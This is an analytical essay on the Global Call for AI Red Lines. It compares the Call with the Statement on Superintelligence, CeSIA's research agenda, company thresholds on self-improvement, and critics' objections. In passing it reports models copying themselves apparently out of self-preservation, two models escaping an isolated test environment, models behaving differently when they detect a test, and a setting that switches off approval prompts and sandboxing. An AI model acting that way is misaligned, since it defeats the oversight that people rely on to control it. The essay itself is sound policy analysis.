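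Anthony Aguirre, the executive director of the Future of Life Institute, was one of the two keynote speakers. Communications of the ACM's *AI Safety Connect Addresses a Key Concern at the U.N. General Assembly* reports that he said "certain systems should not be built or deployed", backed red lines as hard limits on what AI agents can do, and described the Global Call as "a very strong consensus". He then discussed the Call with Iliadis and Segerie. Iliadis asked whether red lines would "stop innovation", as many people fear. Aguirre replied that unregulated development is not the same as progress, and pointed to nuclear technology, where countries had cooperated to prevent the worst outcomes.

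Aguirre also rejected the picture of AI as a train on a single track, where people can choose only how fast it goes. His view is a little surprising, since he heads the organization behind the 2023 pause letter, but it fits the Statement on Superintelligence, which the institute published less than four weeks later. That statement is about the direction AI development should not take, and it sets no pace for other AI development.

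The institute was presumably already collecting signatures for the Statement by 25 September, so Aguirre's praise for red lines is good evidence that he saw no conflict between the two appeals. It doesn't show how he thought they fitted together, and the institute seems never to have explained this. It did not mention the Global Call in the Statement's press release or in its October newsletter, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. Outside the institute, Mowshowitz, who signed the Statement, also left out the Global Call, then one month old, when he wrote a short history of such appeals. He listed the 2023 pause letter, the extinction statement and the new text.

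### The two lists compared

The organizers of the Global Call selected prominent people and institutions, while the Future of Life Institute sought out famous signatories but also let the public sign its *Statement on Superintelligence*. More than 800 of the famous signatories had signed on the day of the launch, according to Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures*. The total on the statement's website later reached 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. The Global Call has a little over 300 individual signatories, but because the two campaigns gathered names differently, the totals don't show which demand was more popular.

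The prominent names are more informative.

| Field | Signed both | Publicly named for the Global Call only | Publicly named for the Statement only |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research | Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao, Daniel Kokotajlo | Ian Goodfellow, Peter Norvig, Jakub Pachocki, Wojciech Zaremba | Nate Soares |
| Nobel laureates in other fields | Daron Acemoğlu | Jennifer Doudna, Giorgio Parisi, Maria Ressa, Joseph Stiglitz | John C. Mather, Frank Wilczek |
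| Politics and security | Mary Robinson | Enrico Letta, Juan Manuel Santos, Audrey Tang | Mike Mullen, Susan Rice |
| Media, arts and business | Stephen Fry, Yuval Noah Harari | Thibaut Bruttin | Steve Bannon, Glenn Beck, Richard Branson, Prince Harry, Steve Wozniak |

The two columns on the right are less certain than the column of people who signed both. Someone may have signed without either campaign advertising it, especially among the Statement's 71,390 signatories. A person who signed only one appeal may have disagreed with the other or never been invited to sign it.

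The campaigns differ partly because each recruited people who could speak to the audience it wanted to persuade. The Global Call has former ministers and UN officials whom diplomats would recognize. The Statement has Bannon, Beck and Prince Harry, who can reach Americans and Britons with no interest in the General Assembly.

Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also signed the Statement, the stronger of the two texts, according to the institute's newsletter. The newsletter doesn't name them, so they may have been more junior than Pachocki or Zaremba. A chief scientist can endorse unspecified red lines without objecting to his employer's plans, but signing a text against developing superintelligence would put him in conflict with a company that exists to build it.

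The people who signed both appeals did not all want the same thing. In comments that Hardin published with the Statement, Bengio explained what science must work out "to safely advance toward superintelligence", so he at least left room for building it one day. The historian Harari called superintelligence "completely unnecessary", and the actor Stephen Fry called it "by far a frontier too far". Kokotajlo called the Statement "basically common sense" and "not an actual detailed policy proposal". Signing both appeals shows that a person found them compatible, but not whether they saw red lines as a step toward a ban, a substitute in case the ban failed, or a separate matter.

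Neither appeal defined its terms very closely, which made it easier to sign both. In the argument that followed the Statement's launch, Tegmark defended this by saying that people had rightly demanded a ban on child labor before anyone had defined "child" or "labor". Segerie defended the Global Call in much the same way, arguing that the principle should come first and the thresholds later. He also said that superintelligence is "very blurry", and that companies might reach it so gradually that nobody would notice them crossing a line. On this view, a ban on superintelligence needs an arbitrary threshold just as much as a red line does.

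### What the organizers said about the Statement

Neither Segerie nor Iliadis appears to have published a response to the Statement on Superintelligence or said whether they signed it. Of the people closely tied to the three organizing institutions, only Russell, the founder of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, is on record as having signed.

The campaign's website doesn't mention the Statement either. The organizers have added a long answer there about what has happened since September 2025, covering their workshops, calls by company chief executives for international oversight, and supportive words from politicians as different as China's premier, Li Qiang, and the American vice president, JD Vance. The Statement would have been an obvious thing to include, since tens of thousands of people had signed its demand for a prohibition, including several of the campaign's own most famous signatories.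 Perhaps the organizers feared that diplomats would see red lines as a first step toward a ban. They may also have seen the Statement as another organization's project. They did not criticize it, though.

In the comments on the launch post, one reader thought the most important red line would be on superintelligence itself, and asked whether the organizers had needed to avoid the subject in their examples to win signatures. Segerie agreed that this red line would be the most important, but said that governments should also restrict the systems that come before superintelligence, which was why the examples included a rule on self-improvement. He did not say whether the organizers had avoided the subject to win signatures.

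In another comment, Segerie listed "more aggressive red lines" that governments might adopt. One would prohibit the release of any AI system with a non-trivial probability of killing everyone, as judged by a panel of experts chosen by an international institution. Another would forbid the development of superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". This is almost word for word the Statement's first condition, though Segerie credited the sentence to a letter from the Vatican. He therefore regarded a conditional prohibition like the one the Future of Life Institute wanted as a possible red line, at the strict end of the range, but had kept it out of the public appeal.

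### Working together afterwards

Segerie had wanted closer cooperation for some time. In a discussion of "orphaned policies", meaning proposals that nobody was campaigning for, he complained that everyone in AI safety was pushing their own idea, and he gave CeSIA's work on red lines as another example. He thought the lack of coordination might be doing harm, and he suggested that making people aware of the risks could be more urgent than arguing for any particular policy, including his own.

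In November 2025, CeSIA published a research agenda for the red lines campaign on a forum for AI alignment researchers. Much of it reads like an answer to that complaint. CeSIA proposed a joint paper in which each partner institution would describe its part in reaching an agreement, and a survey, perhaps of civil society organizations, to decide which red lines should come first.

The agenda also drew on the work of MIRI, which is not among the Global Call's signatory organizations. CeSIA recommended MIRI's draft treaty and one other draft as interesting starting points that lawyers could adapt for the legal wording of an agreement. It also considered how governments should respond if somebody crosses a red line. The mildest response it considered was the procedure for non-compliant models in the European Union's code of practice for AI companies. Beyond that, it imagined a scale of political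 measures from taxes to the severe protective actions in MIRI's treaty, which include sabotage and military strikes.

None of this amounts to an endorsement of MIRI's measures, which CeSIA placed at the far end of a list of options. A lawyer can reuse a treaty's inspection clauses without its prohibitions. CeSIA also warned that badly chosen red lines could do more harm than good. For example, it said that a ban on systems at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, would in hindsight probably have been a mistake. Still, CeSIA had kept the word "extinction" out of its own appeal and was now recommending MIRI's text to researchers, though it was more careful with diplomats.

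CeSIA turned to the companies for the red lines themselves. It had organized a workshop in New York in October on coordination among the leading AI developers, and it wanted to be able to say that all of them already supported some minimum red line. It proposed starting by merging two existing thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI's threshold applies when a model can improve itself by doing all of that research. One sign would be a generational leap between models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. When a model reaches this threshold, OpenAI's policy is to halt development, as it is for cyberattack capability.

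Anthropic defined its threshold by effective computation, a measure that counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips. The company would reach the threshold if AI compressed two years of average progress into one. Anthropic estimates that effective computation grew about 35-fold a year between 2018 and early 2024, so two years of progress is roughly a thousandfold increase (35 × 35). The two definitions are close enough that merging them looks feasible, but persuading the companies to let anyone else enforce the result would be harder.

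In 2026 CeSIA kept working with people who had signed both appeals. *Attachez vos ceintures*, CeSIA's July newsletter, reports an open letter of 9 July to the president of the European Commission. Its signatories included Bengio, Russell, six European organizations besides CeSIA, and Brando Benifei, one of the two members of the European Parliament who steered the AI Act through. They urged the Commission to enforce the Act, which allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. They did not ask for a new red line or a pause.

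## Were red lines meant to lead to wider limits?

The organizers apparently never publicly described red lines as the first stage of a pause or a ban. They did call the appeal a first step, which people who wanted wider limits could read in several ways. Governments might agree that AI needs limits and choose them later. They might adopt mild rules and tighten them over the years. Or they might adopt a rule so strict that no company could release a system before proving it safe, which would work much like the conditional prohibition in the Statement on Superintelligence.

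There is good evidence that the organizers meant the appeal as a diplomatic first step, but very little that they planned to start with mild limits and tighten them later. Some people close to the campaign, especially Stuart Russell, did want rules requiring proof in advance. By summer 2026, Segerie was also calling for a pause, but in his own name rather than the coalition's.

### Agreement first, red lines second

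After the launch, a critic on the forum complained that the examples sounded like any other request for regulation. Segerie replied that "the call was the first step" and that the second was "finding the best red lines", but he did not mention a third step.

The plan in the launch post, *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, follows the same pattern. The organizers hoped that a group of willing countries would put red lines on the agendas of the G7, the G20 and BRICS, a bloc of large emerging economies. The UN's new scientific panel could advise on which red lines were clear enough to verify. States could then endorse a few at the AI summit in India in February 2026 and define more at a UN meeting in Geneva in July. The plan does not include a general halt to AI development. It ends with a treaty with a list of prohibitions, a way to check compliance and an independent oversight body.

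The OECD article, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, ends with a section on red lines as "the groundwork for broader cooperation". The cooperation it describes consists of compatible technical standards, the reporting and monitoring of incidents, and preparation for emergencies. A government could do all of this without stopping any training runs, so "broader cooperation" need not mean wider limits.

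Russell came closer to describing a sequence in a podcast interview, The Trajectory's *Avoiding the Cliff of Uncontrollable AI*. He compared the AI race to a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would do better if all held back, but each has a reason to press on whatever the others do. He wanted governments to set enforceable red lines, and thought international coordination might begin with principles everyone accepts and then move to harder problems. Those problems could include superintelligence, but they could just as well be the inspections and penalties that any red line would need.

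### Starting mild and tightening later

Segerie was willing to go further than the published examples. His reply to the critic included the two "more aggressive red lines". One would prohibit releasing any system with a non-trivial probability of killing everyone, and the other was the Vatican letter's conditional ban on superintelligence. He then added two from OpenAI's policy, on self-improvement and cyberattacks, that he thought might be "already operational".

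The two aggressive red lines would restrict a great deal. Few people would call even a 1% chance of extinction trivial, so a model with that risk could not go on sale. But Segerie offered both, alongside the others, as candidates for the second step, and did not propose that governments adopt gentler red lines first and then move on to these.

CeSIA's research agenda of November 2025 recommends that a treaty include a way to update its technical thresholds, and some of its prohibitions, as the science develops. Such updates could loosen limits as well as widen them. A treaty would have had to loosen the ban that CeSIA gives as an example of a premature one, on systems at the level of GPT-3.

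The agenda also suggests that a government that began with a mild rule and waited for a reason to tighten it might wait too long. Like Segerie, CeSIA thought superintelligence might arrive gradually, and it did not expect a big warning beforehand. People might cross "the point of no return without realizing it", so any useful red line had to come before that point.

The examples on the organizers' website would have been an easy place to tighten their demands, if they had planned to. The organizers revised these examples between the launch and July 2026, but hardly in the direction of a ban. The new example on children would prohibit AI from generating sexual abuse material and from "hidden or manipulative interactions with minors". It would also require companies to assess, before release, how child-facing products affect children's rights, and to keep monitoring the products afterwards.

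The new example on persuasion applies only if a system is demonstrably more persuasive than human experts and somebody is using it to manipulate large populations, for instance before an election. A company could therefore build a system that persuasive and sell it for other purposes.

The entry on cyberattacks became longer and more exact. It now covers, at a minimum:

- mass scams that let novices steal login details;
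- attacks on well-defended infrastructure that an AI system carries out alone from beginning to end;
- the discovery and exploitation of unknown software flaws faster than defenders can repair them.

It still prohibits only the "uncontrolled release" of systems that can do these things. The organizers didn't change the wording on self-copying and shutdown, the two examples that restrict development. A campaign moving quietly toward a ban would probably have changed those first.

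The FAQ on the website of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* also describes red lines as a way to prevent severe risks "while allowing safe innovation to continue". A supporter of a ban could accept that sentence, since the word "safe" leaves open what may continue. A suspicious reader might think the organizers left out a ban for tactical reasons, as they had done with the word "extinction". But that would be a guess based on an omission, whereas the revisions are evidence of what the organizers chose to add.

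### Proof before release

The case for treating red lines as a conditional prohibition rests mostly on the OECD article's demand for "proof in advance". A developer who cannot supply the proof must go "back to the drawing board". The article argues that fines and criminal penalties may deter some harms but are no use against an irreversible loss of human control, because afterwards there may be nobody able to impose them.

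The article gives two reasons why developers of today's language models probably can't supply it. First, the models' inner workings are so opaque that nobody can predict precisely and with high confidence what they will do. Second, even if somebody could fully analyze a model, they would probably find that it crosses the line, because developers train these models to imitate human text and people do many things that a red line would forbid. The article mentions models that copy themselves, apparently out of something like an urge for self-preservation.

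Ordinary testing would not be enough either. A model may fail on very few of a million random prompts, but people who want to misuse it will search for the ones that make it fail. The article therefore calls for reliable behavior in response to "essentially all human inputs". It suggests developers may have to invest in new kinds of systems whose safety they can verify, which could mean giving up the technology behind every major chatbot.

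CeSIA also had a demanding standard in mind. Its research agenda noted that civil aviation regulators limit catastrophic failures of an aircraft system to about one in a billion flight hours, and called it "neat to reach this standard at least" for existential risk. For an AI system running all 8,760 hours of a year, that comes to about one chance in 114,000 per year. Segerie had illustrated a threshold with a figure of one in 10,000 per year, which is about eleven times as high.

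OpenAI has since accepted part of the principle. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, the company wrote that "structured safety documentation should be required" before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) continues. Ideally the documents would be safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence that a system is safe enough. But OpenAI called that an aspiration and acknowledged how hard it would be to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. It thus concedes that it can't yet argue for safety to the standard Russell and CeSIA have in mind.

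When Russell signed the Statement on Superintelligence, he insisted that a demand for proof is different from an ordinary ban. He had said something similar about the 2023 pause letter. The World Economic Forum's *Understanding AI Development* reports his view that the letter was meant to address the gap between fast technology and slow regulation, not to ban AI research. In a question session for the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, he proposed red lines against AI systems copying themselves, advising on bioweapons or impersonating humans, with proof of compliance required before deployment.

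Legally, a ban forbids a technology, while a proof requirement allows any developer to sell a product once it can show that the product won't cause a specified harm. How long the prohibition lasts under a proof requirement therefore depends on when engineers can supply the proof. Russell wants them to work on mathematical guarantees about how AI systems behave, and a company that found such guarantees could sell its product immediately.

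The practical difference between the proof requirement and a ban may be small for years. The requirement is harsher in one way, since even MIRI's draft treaty would let existing models stay in use, whereas a strict behavior red line could take them off the market. The requirement is milder in another way, because the article asks for proof before deployment, so a company could keep training larger models that it couldn't release. But selling models helps pay for that training, and investors might not cover the lost income for long.

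It is doubtful how much of this can be attributed to the coalition. Russell founded one of the three organizing institutions, and the website lists its executive director, Mark Nitzberg, as an organizer. But the website names only CeSIA and The Future Society as managing the campaign, and the appeal calls for "clear and verifiable red lines" without requiring proof in advance. A government could satisfy the appeal with inspections and still let companies release systems until an inspector caught a violation.

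### The missing red line on superintelligence

When a reader noted that superintelligence was missing from the examples, Segerie pointed to the rule on self-improvement. The reasoning is that superintelligence will probably come from AI systems that do AI research, each building a better successor. An effective red line on that process would do much of what a ban on superintelligence is meant to do. It is the best candidate for a hidden ban among the eight original examples.

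The reader doubted that a red line on AI self-improvement would work. AI companies already use AI to write code, help design hardware, run evaluations and give feedback during training, so some self-improvement is routine. If the red line covered only fully autonomous self-improvement, a company could keep a person in the loop to "rubber-stamp AI decisions", which might hardly slow progress. If it also covered partial autonomy, somebody would have to measure how autonomous a company's research was, and even a good measure might only delay superintelligence. The reader suggested measuring AI's abilities directly instead, for example by how well agents run small businesses or manage software projects over long periods, and drawing the red line at a dangerous level.

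The example's wording strengthens the objection. It prohibits systems that improve themselves "without explicit human authorization", so a manager's signature would arguably be enough. It does not require the manager to understand what the system has proposed or to have time to refuse.

Kahn's *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, its AI agents now do three days' work for every day worked by its human researchers. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, with people supervising. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* lists an automated AI researcher among the company's main goals, along with finding ways for people to remain "part of the self-improvement loop". OpenAI could probably carry out that plan without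 crossing the red line as the organizers worded it, as long as somebody authorized each step.

### What OpenAI's threshold would allow

The self-improvement threshold that Segerie borrowed from OpenAI is more exact and better shows how such a red line would operate. The *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's policy for tracking abilities that could cause severe harm, calls this level "Critical". A model would reach it by being a superhuman research scientist, or by speeding up AI progress to five times the 2024 pace for several months. OpenAI's example is a generational improvement, such as the one from its o1 model to o3, in four weeks, which implies about twenty weeks at the 2024 pace.

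The table applies the test of speed and is based on the assumptions that OpenAI does not yet regard the model as a superhuman researcher and that "several months" means six.

| Pace of progress | Weeks per generation | Generations in 26 weeks | What OpenAI may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in 2024 | 20 | 1.3 | Continue |
| Four times as fast | 5 | 5.2 | Continue, however long this lasts |
| Five times as fast, for one month | 4 | | Continue |
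| Five times as fast, for six months | 4 | 6.5 | Halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards |

By the time the halt began, the company would have made as much progress in half a year as it once made in two and a half years. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a forum post from May 2026, puts the figure at roughly three years and concludes that the threshold comes too late. The post contrasts this threshold with Anthropic's, which requires only a doubling of the pace.

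It also objects that OpenAI would decide for itself whether it had crossed the line. Outside bodies had tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks, but the company's report on the model named no outside evaluator for self-improvement. Another clause lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparable system without comparable protection, provided OpenAI announces this publicly and remains more protective than the competitor.

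A fivefold speedup is also hard to measure well. One of the better estimates of how fast algorithms improve, by the research group Epoch AI, ranges from 4.5 to 14.3 months, a factor of about three. The post proposes a simpler rule, under which development would halt when AI could succeed half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two months. That is roughly how long a good researcher needs to write a paper that a leading AI conference accepts. An independent body would measure this. The rule is close to what the reader of the launch post had suggested, and it would apply to a capable system whether or not a person had approved each stage of its development.

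In the discussion below the post, one participant argued for stopping immediately because each new model makes a later pause harder. The reply was that "ideally, we would pause right now", but that a red line in the future was "more politically acceptable" than one for today. On this view, a red line is a pause with a delayed start. This is the plainest statement of that idea in the material around the campaign, but it came from a forum discussion, not from the coalition.

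OpenAI has announced that a model crossed its threshold for cyberattacks but, as far as the available evidence shows, has not yet announced that one crossed the similar threshold for self-improvement. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a broad goal. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached that level.

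OpenAI kept working on the model but paused activities that failed to meet new security requirements. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned run on hold, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). When it confirmed that the threshold had been crossed, 25 days after the first warning, it was already preparing to release Astra with stronger safeguards. The threshold did affect OpenAI, which reported high costs and delays to its research. But OpenAI judged its own safeguards, so it also decided when the restrictions could end.

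The definition of Critical self-improvement probably still stands. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. In August it announced that it would "evolve" the framework to suit more capable models, and in September it applied the framework to Astra and said it was writing rules for safety cases. OpenAI does not appear to have published a new definition since then.

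OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026 under the names of Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, calls for broader limits, on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on learning and technology, quotes the post's two principles in a commentary with the same title (Downes 2026). The limits should be "evolving", and developers should demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each new threshold of capability. Downes thought this was a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh on the second principle, which resembles Russell's demand for proof. But limits that rise as AI improves would become looser over time, not stricter as people hope mild red lines will.

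### Segerie's appeals for a pause

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from an isolated environment during a test of their hacking skills. The incident affected Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. After OpenAI announced its two-week pause, Segerie wrote on the forum that Anthropic was "defecting by not announcing a pause, even a short, symbolic one". Anthropic had recently disclosed its own security incident, which involved three organizations.

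Segerie, who had publicly welcomed Anthropic's lead over OpenAI, thought even a week's pause would help make pausing normal. He pointed out that Anthropic's policy committed it to matching a competitor's efforts to reduce risk, though he accepted that the policy did not strictly require a pause.

Some readers suspected that OpenAI's pause was mostly for show, or that OpenAI had needed to fix its training for commercial reasons anyway. Another suggestion was that Anthropic publish a safety standard and let outsiders verify it. Segerie would have accepted that, but he thought political will was scarcer than standards. To him, a published standard was "cheap talk", whereas a pause would require the company to give something up and would make international news. A year earlier he had defended an appeal that committed its signatories to very little, arguing that the headlines about it were already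 worth having. He still wanted headlines, but now he also wanted a company to give something up.

In another post about the incidents, he said he expected governments to do little more than tighten export controls, and OpenAI to resume training after mild improvements. He complained that OpenAI had already declared its own safeguards "adequate" in July. He wrote that it was time to set out more clearly "the red lines and the specifications to lift a pause".

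This reverses the order Segerie had proposed in 2025, when agreement on red lines was to come before any company had to stop. The company would stop first, and the red lines would define what it had to achieve before starting again. PauseAI's proposal has the same structure, although Segerie was asking Anthropic only for a short, voluntary halt.

Segerie gave these opinions on a forum, and the Global Call's website does not repeat them. Iliadis, the other lead organizer, does not seem to have joined Segerie's appeal to Anthropic. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and a signatory, did move in a similar direction. Kahn reports that he warned of the risks of self-improving AI and hoped for a slowdown.

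CeSIA and The Future Society came closest to seeking a wider limit in September 2026, in a joint statement with AI Safety Connect on recursive self-improvement. The statement effectively proposes a conditional prohibition, though it doesn't call it one. They published it separately from the Global Call and did not ask the Call's signatories to endorse it.

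## What did critics say the call left out?

The fullest criticism of the Global Call came from Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the organizers had published their launch post. In autumn 2025 Segerie wrote there that almost every member of the UN Security Council favored AI regulation or some kind of red line. Habryka answered that he was "overall glad about this project" but couldn't find a clear line in it. After they argued further, he was "a lot less confident" that the project had been good. He was speaking for himself and did not ask for a pause or a ban. His main complaint was that the call was vague, which would apply equally to a vague campaign for modest rules.

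### Lines that were not red

Habryka took a red line to mean a clear threshold that, once visibly crossed, leads governments to take drastic action. He went through the organizers' examples and found almost none that fit. Governments already used AI for mass surveillance, and people already used it to impersonate others. Models kept improving on tests of self-replication, with no obvious point at which to stop them. He thought the line on weapons of mass destruction was "arguably already met".

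Habryka first raised the weapons problem in response to António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, who wanted to ensure that AI "never lowers the barriers to acquiring or deploying prohibited weapons". Habryka wrote that current systems' help to a would-be maker of bioweapons is not very large, but is greater than zero. Companies had therefore already crossed the line Guterres described, if his remark is taken literally, and Habryka asked whether Guterres wanted to ban all AI development immediately.

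Segerie replied that this was Guterres's line, not the campaign's, and that some red lines are useless or even harmful. That is fair, but the campaign's own example has the same fault. It prohibits deploying systems that "facilitate" the development of such weapons, and even a little help would count. The FAQ for the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* cites the companies' own assessments, which put the biological risk of their newest models at medium to high. Either companies have already crossed the line, or it lies above the present level of risk and the organizers haven't said where.

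Segerie also defended leaving specific lines out of the appeal, because he thought that including any would have made it fail. But as Transformer pointed out at the launch, scientists had named specific lines in the 2024 Beijing statement, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*. The statement also made developers responsible for showing that they would not cross the lines, for instance through "quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs". So scientists could agree on something more definite. Segerie may well have been right that politicians could not, but then Habryka was also right to complain that the organizers had watered the text down for broad support until it barely meant anything.

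The organizers then looked for clearer lines. On 4 December 2025 they brought 76 experts together in London for a closed discussion, summarized in The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026). Some of the proposals come much closer to what Habryka had asked for. One would ban models that update their own weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) while in use, and another would deny advanced models direct access to the hardware they run on. An inspector could check for either. However, The Future Society notes that the participants did not reach full consensus on the proposals. The experts also discussed triggers that would slow or stop development before people lost control, but these were "yet to be defined".

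### Jobs, misinformation and water

Habryka invented three more red lines to show how little the organizers' definition excluded. The first prohibited deploying AI systems that threaten the jobs of any substantial fraction of the population. The second prohibited systems that communicate inaccurate information or that people use for propaganda. The third prohibited developing systems that take water from nearby communities during a shortage.

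Habryka thought all three were terrible policies with no clear trigger. A chatbot that got one date wrong would violate the second. But each prohibits a use or behavior of AI that somebody could consider too dangerous to permit, so each fits the definition. He wrote that they would have served just as well as the real examples on the organizers' list. Since the organizers would presumably reject all three, he concluded that they must want "a relatively narrow set of policies" and had failed to make clear which, and he called this "quite sneaky".

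Habryka didn't think the word "international" helped either. He argued that if the United States alone passed a law broadly restricting AI development, no signatory would complain that it wasn't a red line. Without that word, he said, a red line is just a law about AI, which lots of people want. He added that even Sam Altman wants one, because a federal law could override state laws.

Segerie answered that the Global Call asked for much more than regulation. It demanded an international agreement, "not your local Californian regulation", with hard prohibitions that a company could not satisfy by running some evaluations and carrying on. It also demanded enforcement, perhaps by an international body that would verify compliance. This is a good answer to the charge that the call was just another request for AI laws, because someone can easily favor disclosure rules at home and still oppose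 a treaty with prohibitions.

It doesn't answer the test, though, because states could also write Habryka's three bad lines into a treaty and enforce them. Segerie's remaining defense was that the call is about unacceptable risks, which it lists. But the list includes "mass unemployment" and "widespread disinformation". This makes the test stronger than Habryka made it, because two of his three bad lines address dangers that the signatories had named. Only the one about water addresses something the call doesn't mention.

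A definition doesn't have to exclude bad examples. The word "treaty" covers foolish treaties, and people can sensibly ask for a treaty on a subject and leave its terms to negotiators. But Habryka's test does show that people can infer little from a signature about which limits the signer wants. Someone who signed the Global Call might want a limit on self-improving AI, a ban on AI that replaces workers, or both.

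### Can an arbitrary line work?

Segerie admitted that red lines on behavior have a grey area, but he argued that a line can be useful even when there is no obvious place to draw it. If superintelligence arrives gradually, as he thought it might, there will be no natural stopping point, and people will have to create one. The limits in aviation and nuclear safety are arbitrary in this sense, and regulators still enforce them.

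He is right about arbitrariness. Nothing special happens to a car at 50 kilometers an hour, but a speed limit of 50 still works because every driver has a speedometer. The campaigners for stronger measures also chose arbitrary but clear limits on training. PauseAI set its limit at 10²⁵ FLOP, and MIRI set its own at 10²⁴ FLOP.

All these limits, however, have an agreed measure. Aviation regulators can argue about how many failures per flight hour to allow because they already agree on what to count. Nobody has agreed what to count for persuasion, self-improvement or help with weapons. Computation is easy to count, but it is only a rough guide to how dangerous a system is. Much of Habryka's objection still holds, because most of the organizers' examples don't yet have a measure that could be used to set a limit.

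The experts in London also found it hard to define "material" manipulation, or to prove that an AI system had caused a particular psychological harm. The Future Society puts "Arbitrary Thresholds" first in its list of hurdles on self-improvement. It says that because self-improvement is already under way, any limit would be "politically and technically contentious".

They had one promising idea, which was to use uplift studies. Researchers would compare how well people do at a task alone, how well they do with an AI system's help, and how well the system does by itself. Regulators could then set a limit on the difference, even an arbitrary one, as Segerie suggested. The measure would be imperfect, because a model that detects a test may behave differently than it does in ordinary use.

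Segerie wanted a technical body to work out such details and revise them as the science advanced, so that the treaty itself could stay general. This would address the concern that diplomats would fix a definition that engineers soon found obsolete. But the body would still need to know what it was supposed to prevent. It could work from an instruction to stop AI from helping novices make nerve gas more than a textbook would, but if it were told only to prevent unacceptable risks, it would also have to make the political decision about which risks are unacceptable.

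His reply also weakened the idea of a red line. He described a threshold beyond which one must "be particularly vigilant, install mitigation, or even halt development", whereas the organizers' definition refers to things too dangerous to permit "under any circumstances". A threshold that may require only extra vigilance is sensible, and company safety policies contain many of them, but it isn't a prohibition.

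### What the signatories thought they had signed

Habryka expected the vagueness to cause "confusion and conflict in the future", when people discovered they had signed up to drastically different things. He accused the organizers of "tactical conflations", seemingly meaning that they used one phrase for several incompatible policies.

Segerie partly agreed, writing, "For this part, you might be right." He expected that negotiating the actual lines could be painful, but said countries had managed to negotiate other treaties. He asked for examples of the conflations and said the FAQ made it clear enough what people were signing. But the FAQ can't make that clear, because the organizers endorse no specific red line in it.

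At least one signatory, Marcus, knew he disagreed with parts of the text. He had "a different take on what precisely current models are doing", as well as his doubts about the word "soon". He told his readers this on the day of the launch, and said he signed because "we have let too much slide". Many people sign petitions they don't fully agree with, and no signatory seems to have complained publicly of being misled.

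Habryka's prediction has not come true, but it hasn't been tested much. He feared a conflict that would begin when somebody used the signatures to support a particular rule. An example would be a government official claiming that Stiglitz and Doudna support a given limit on training because they signed the Global Call. CeSIA and The Future Society avoided using the signatures this way in September 2026 by publishing their statement on recursive self-improvement separately.

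### The attention to autonomous weapons

Habryka was also "pretty sad about the focus on autonomous weapons", though he called this a much smaller concern. He wrote that such weapons have very little to do with catastrophic or existential risk. He thought the focus encouraged misunderstandings about where the danger lies and would lead to "risk compensation", the tendency of people who feel protected against one risk to take more of others. For example, a government that had banned autonomous weapons might feel it had dealt with dangerous AI and become less careful about other AI risks.

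There was a focus on autonomous weapons, but it came mainly from the diplomats. The appeal's own text doesn't mention these weapons, which appear only as one of the eight examples. According to UN News (2025), Guterres made human control over the use of force one of his four priorities for governments and repeated his call for a ban. His other priorities were coherent regulation across the world, the integrity of information, and the gap in AI capacity between rich and poor countries. When Segerie listed the countries that supported red lines at the Security Council, he quoted China and France, which had both talked about weapons that operate without human control. Much of the support he was celebrating was for one red line that diplomats had been discussing for years.

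Segerie replied that Guterres was "not very knowledgeable about AI, but he wants to do good", and that campaigners should start from such people's current understanding and direct their energy toward better policies. He added that the appeal opens with the prospect of AI far surpassing human abilities and gives loss of control its own paragraph.

Later events suggest that he was at least partly right. CeSIA has collected politicians' statements about AI from nearly 200,000 public documents, covering 19 countries and international organizations. Loss of control is the fourth most discussed risk, and it comes up in both the United States and China. Segerie also reported that the Security Council, prompted by France, had taken up loss of control over AI as a security issue for the first time. It would be hard to show that the Global Call caused any of this, but attention to autonomous weapons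 evidently didn't stop politicians from talking about loss of control, the danger Habryka cared about more.

### Manheim and the moving sign

David Manheim, who works on AI policy and catastrophic risks, made a different criticism of red lines in early 2026, soon after Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4.6. His LessWrong post takes its title, *Smokey, This is not 'Nam*, from the film *The Big Lebowski*, in which a bowler pulls a gun on an opponent for stepping over the line. Manheim complained that AI companies step over lines all the time and nothing happens to them. He quoted the Global Call's deadline and asked, "by the end of 2026, which red lines will be left to enforce?"

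He listed several lines that he thought companies had crossed:

- Companies had promised to watch for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but Anthropic focused mainly on biological ones, and Manheim thought models had long since begun to help novices with chemical weapons.
- Early proposals had treated AI that acts independently online as an obvious danger. Companies now sold it as a product, and OpenAI's coding tool had a setting, nicknamed "yolo", that switched off both the requests for approval and the protective sandbox.
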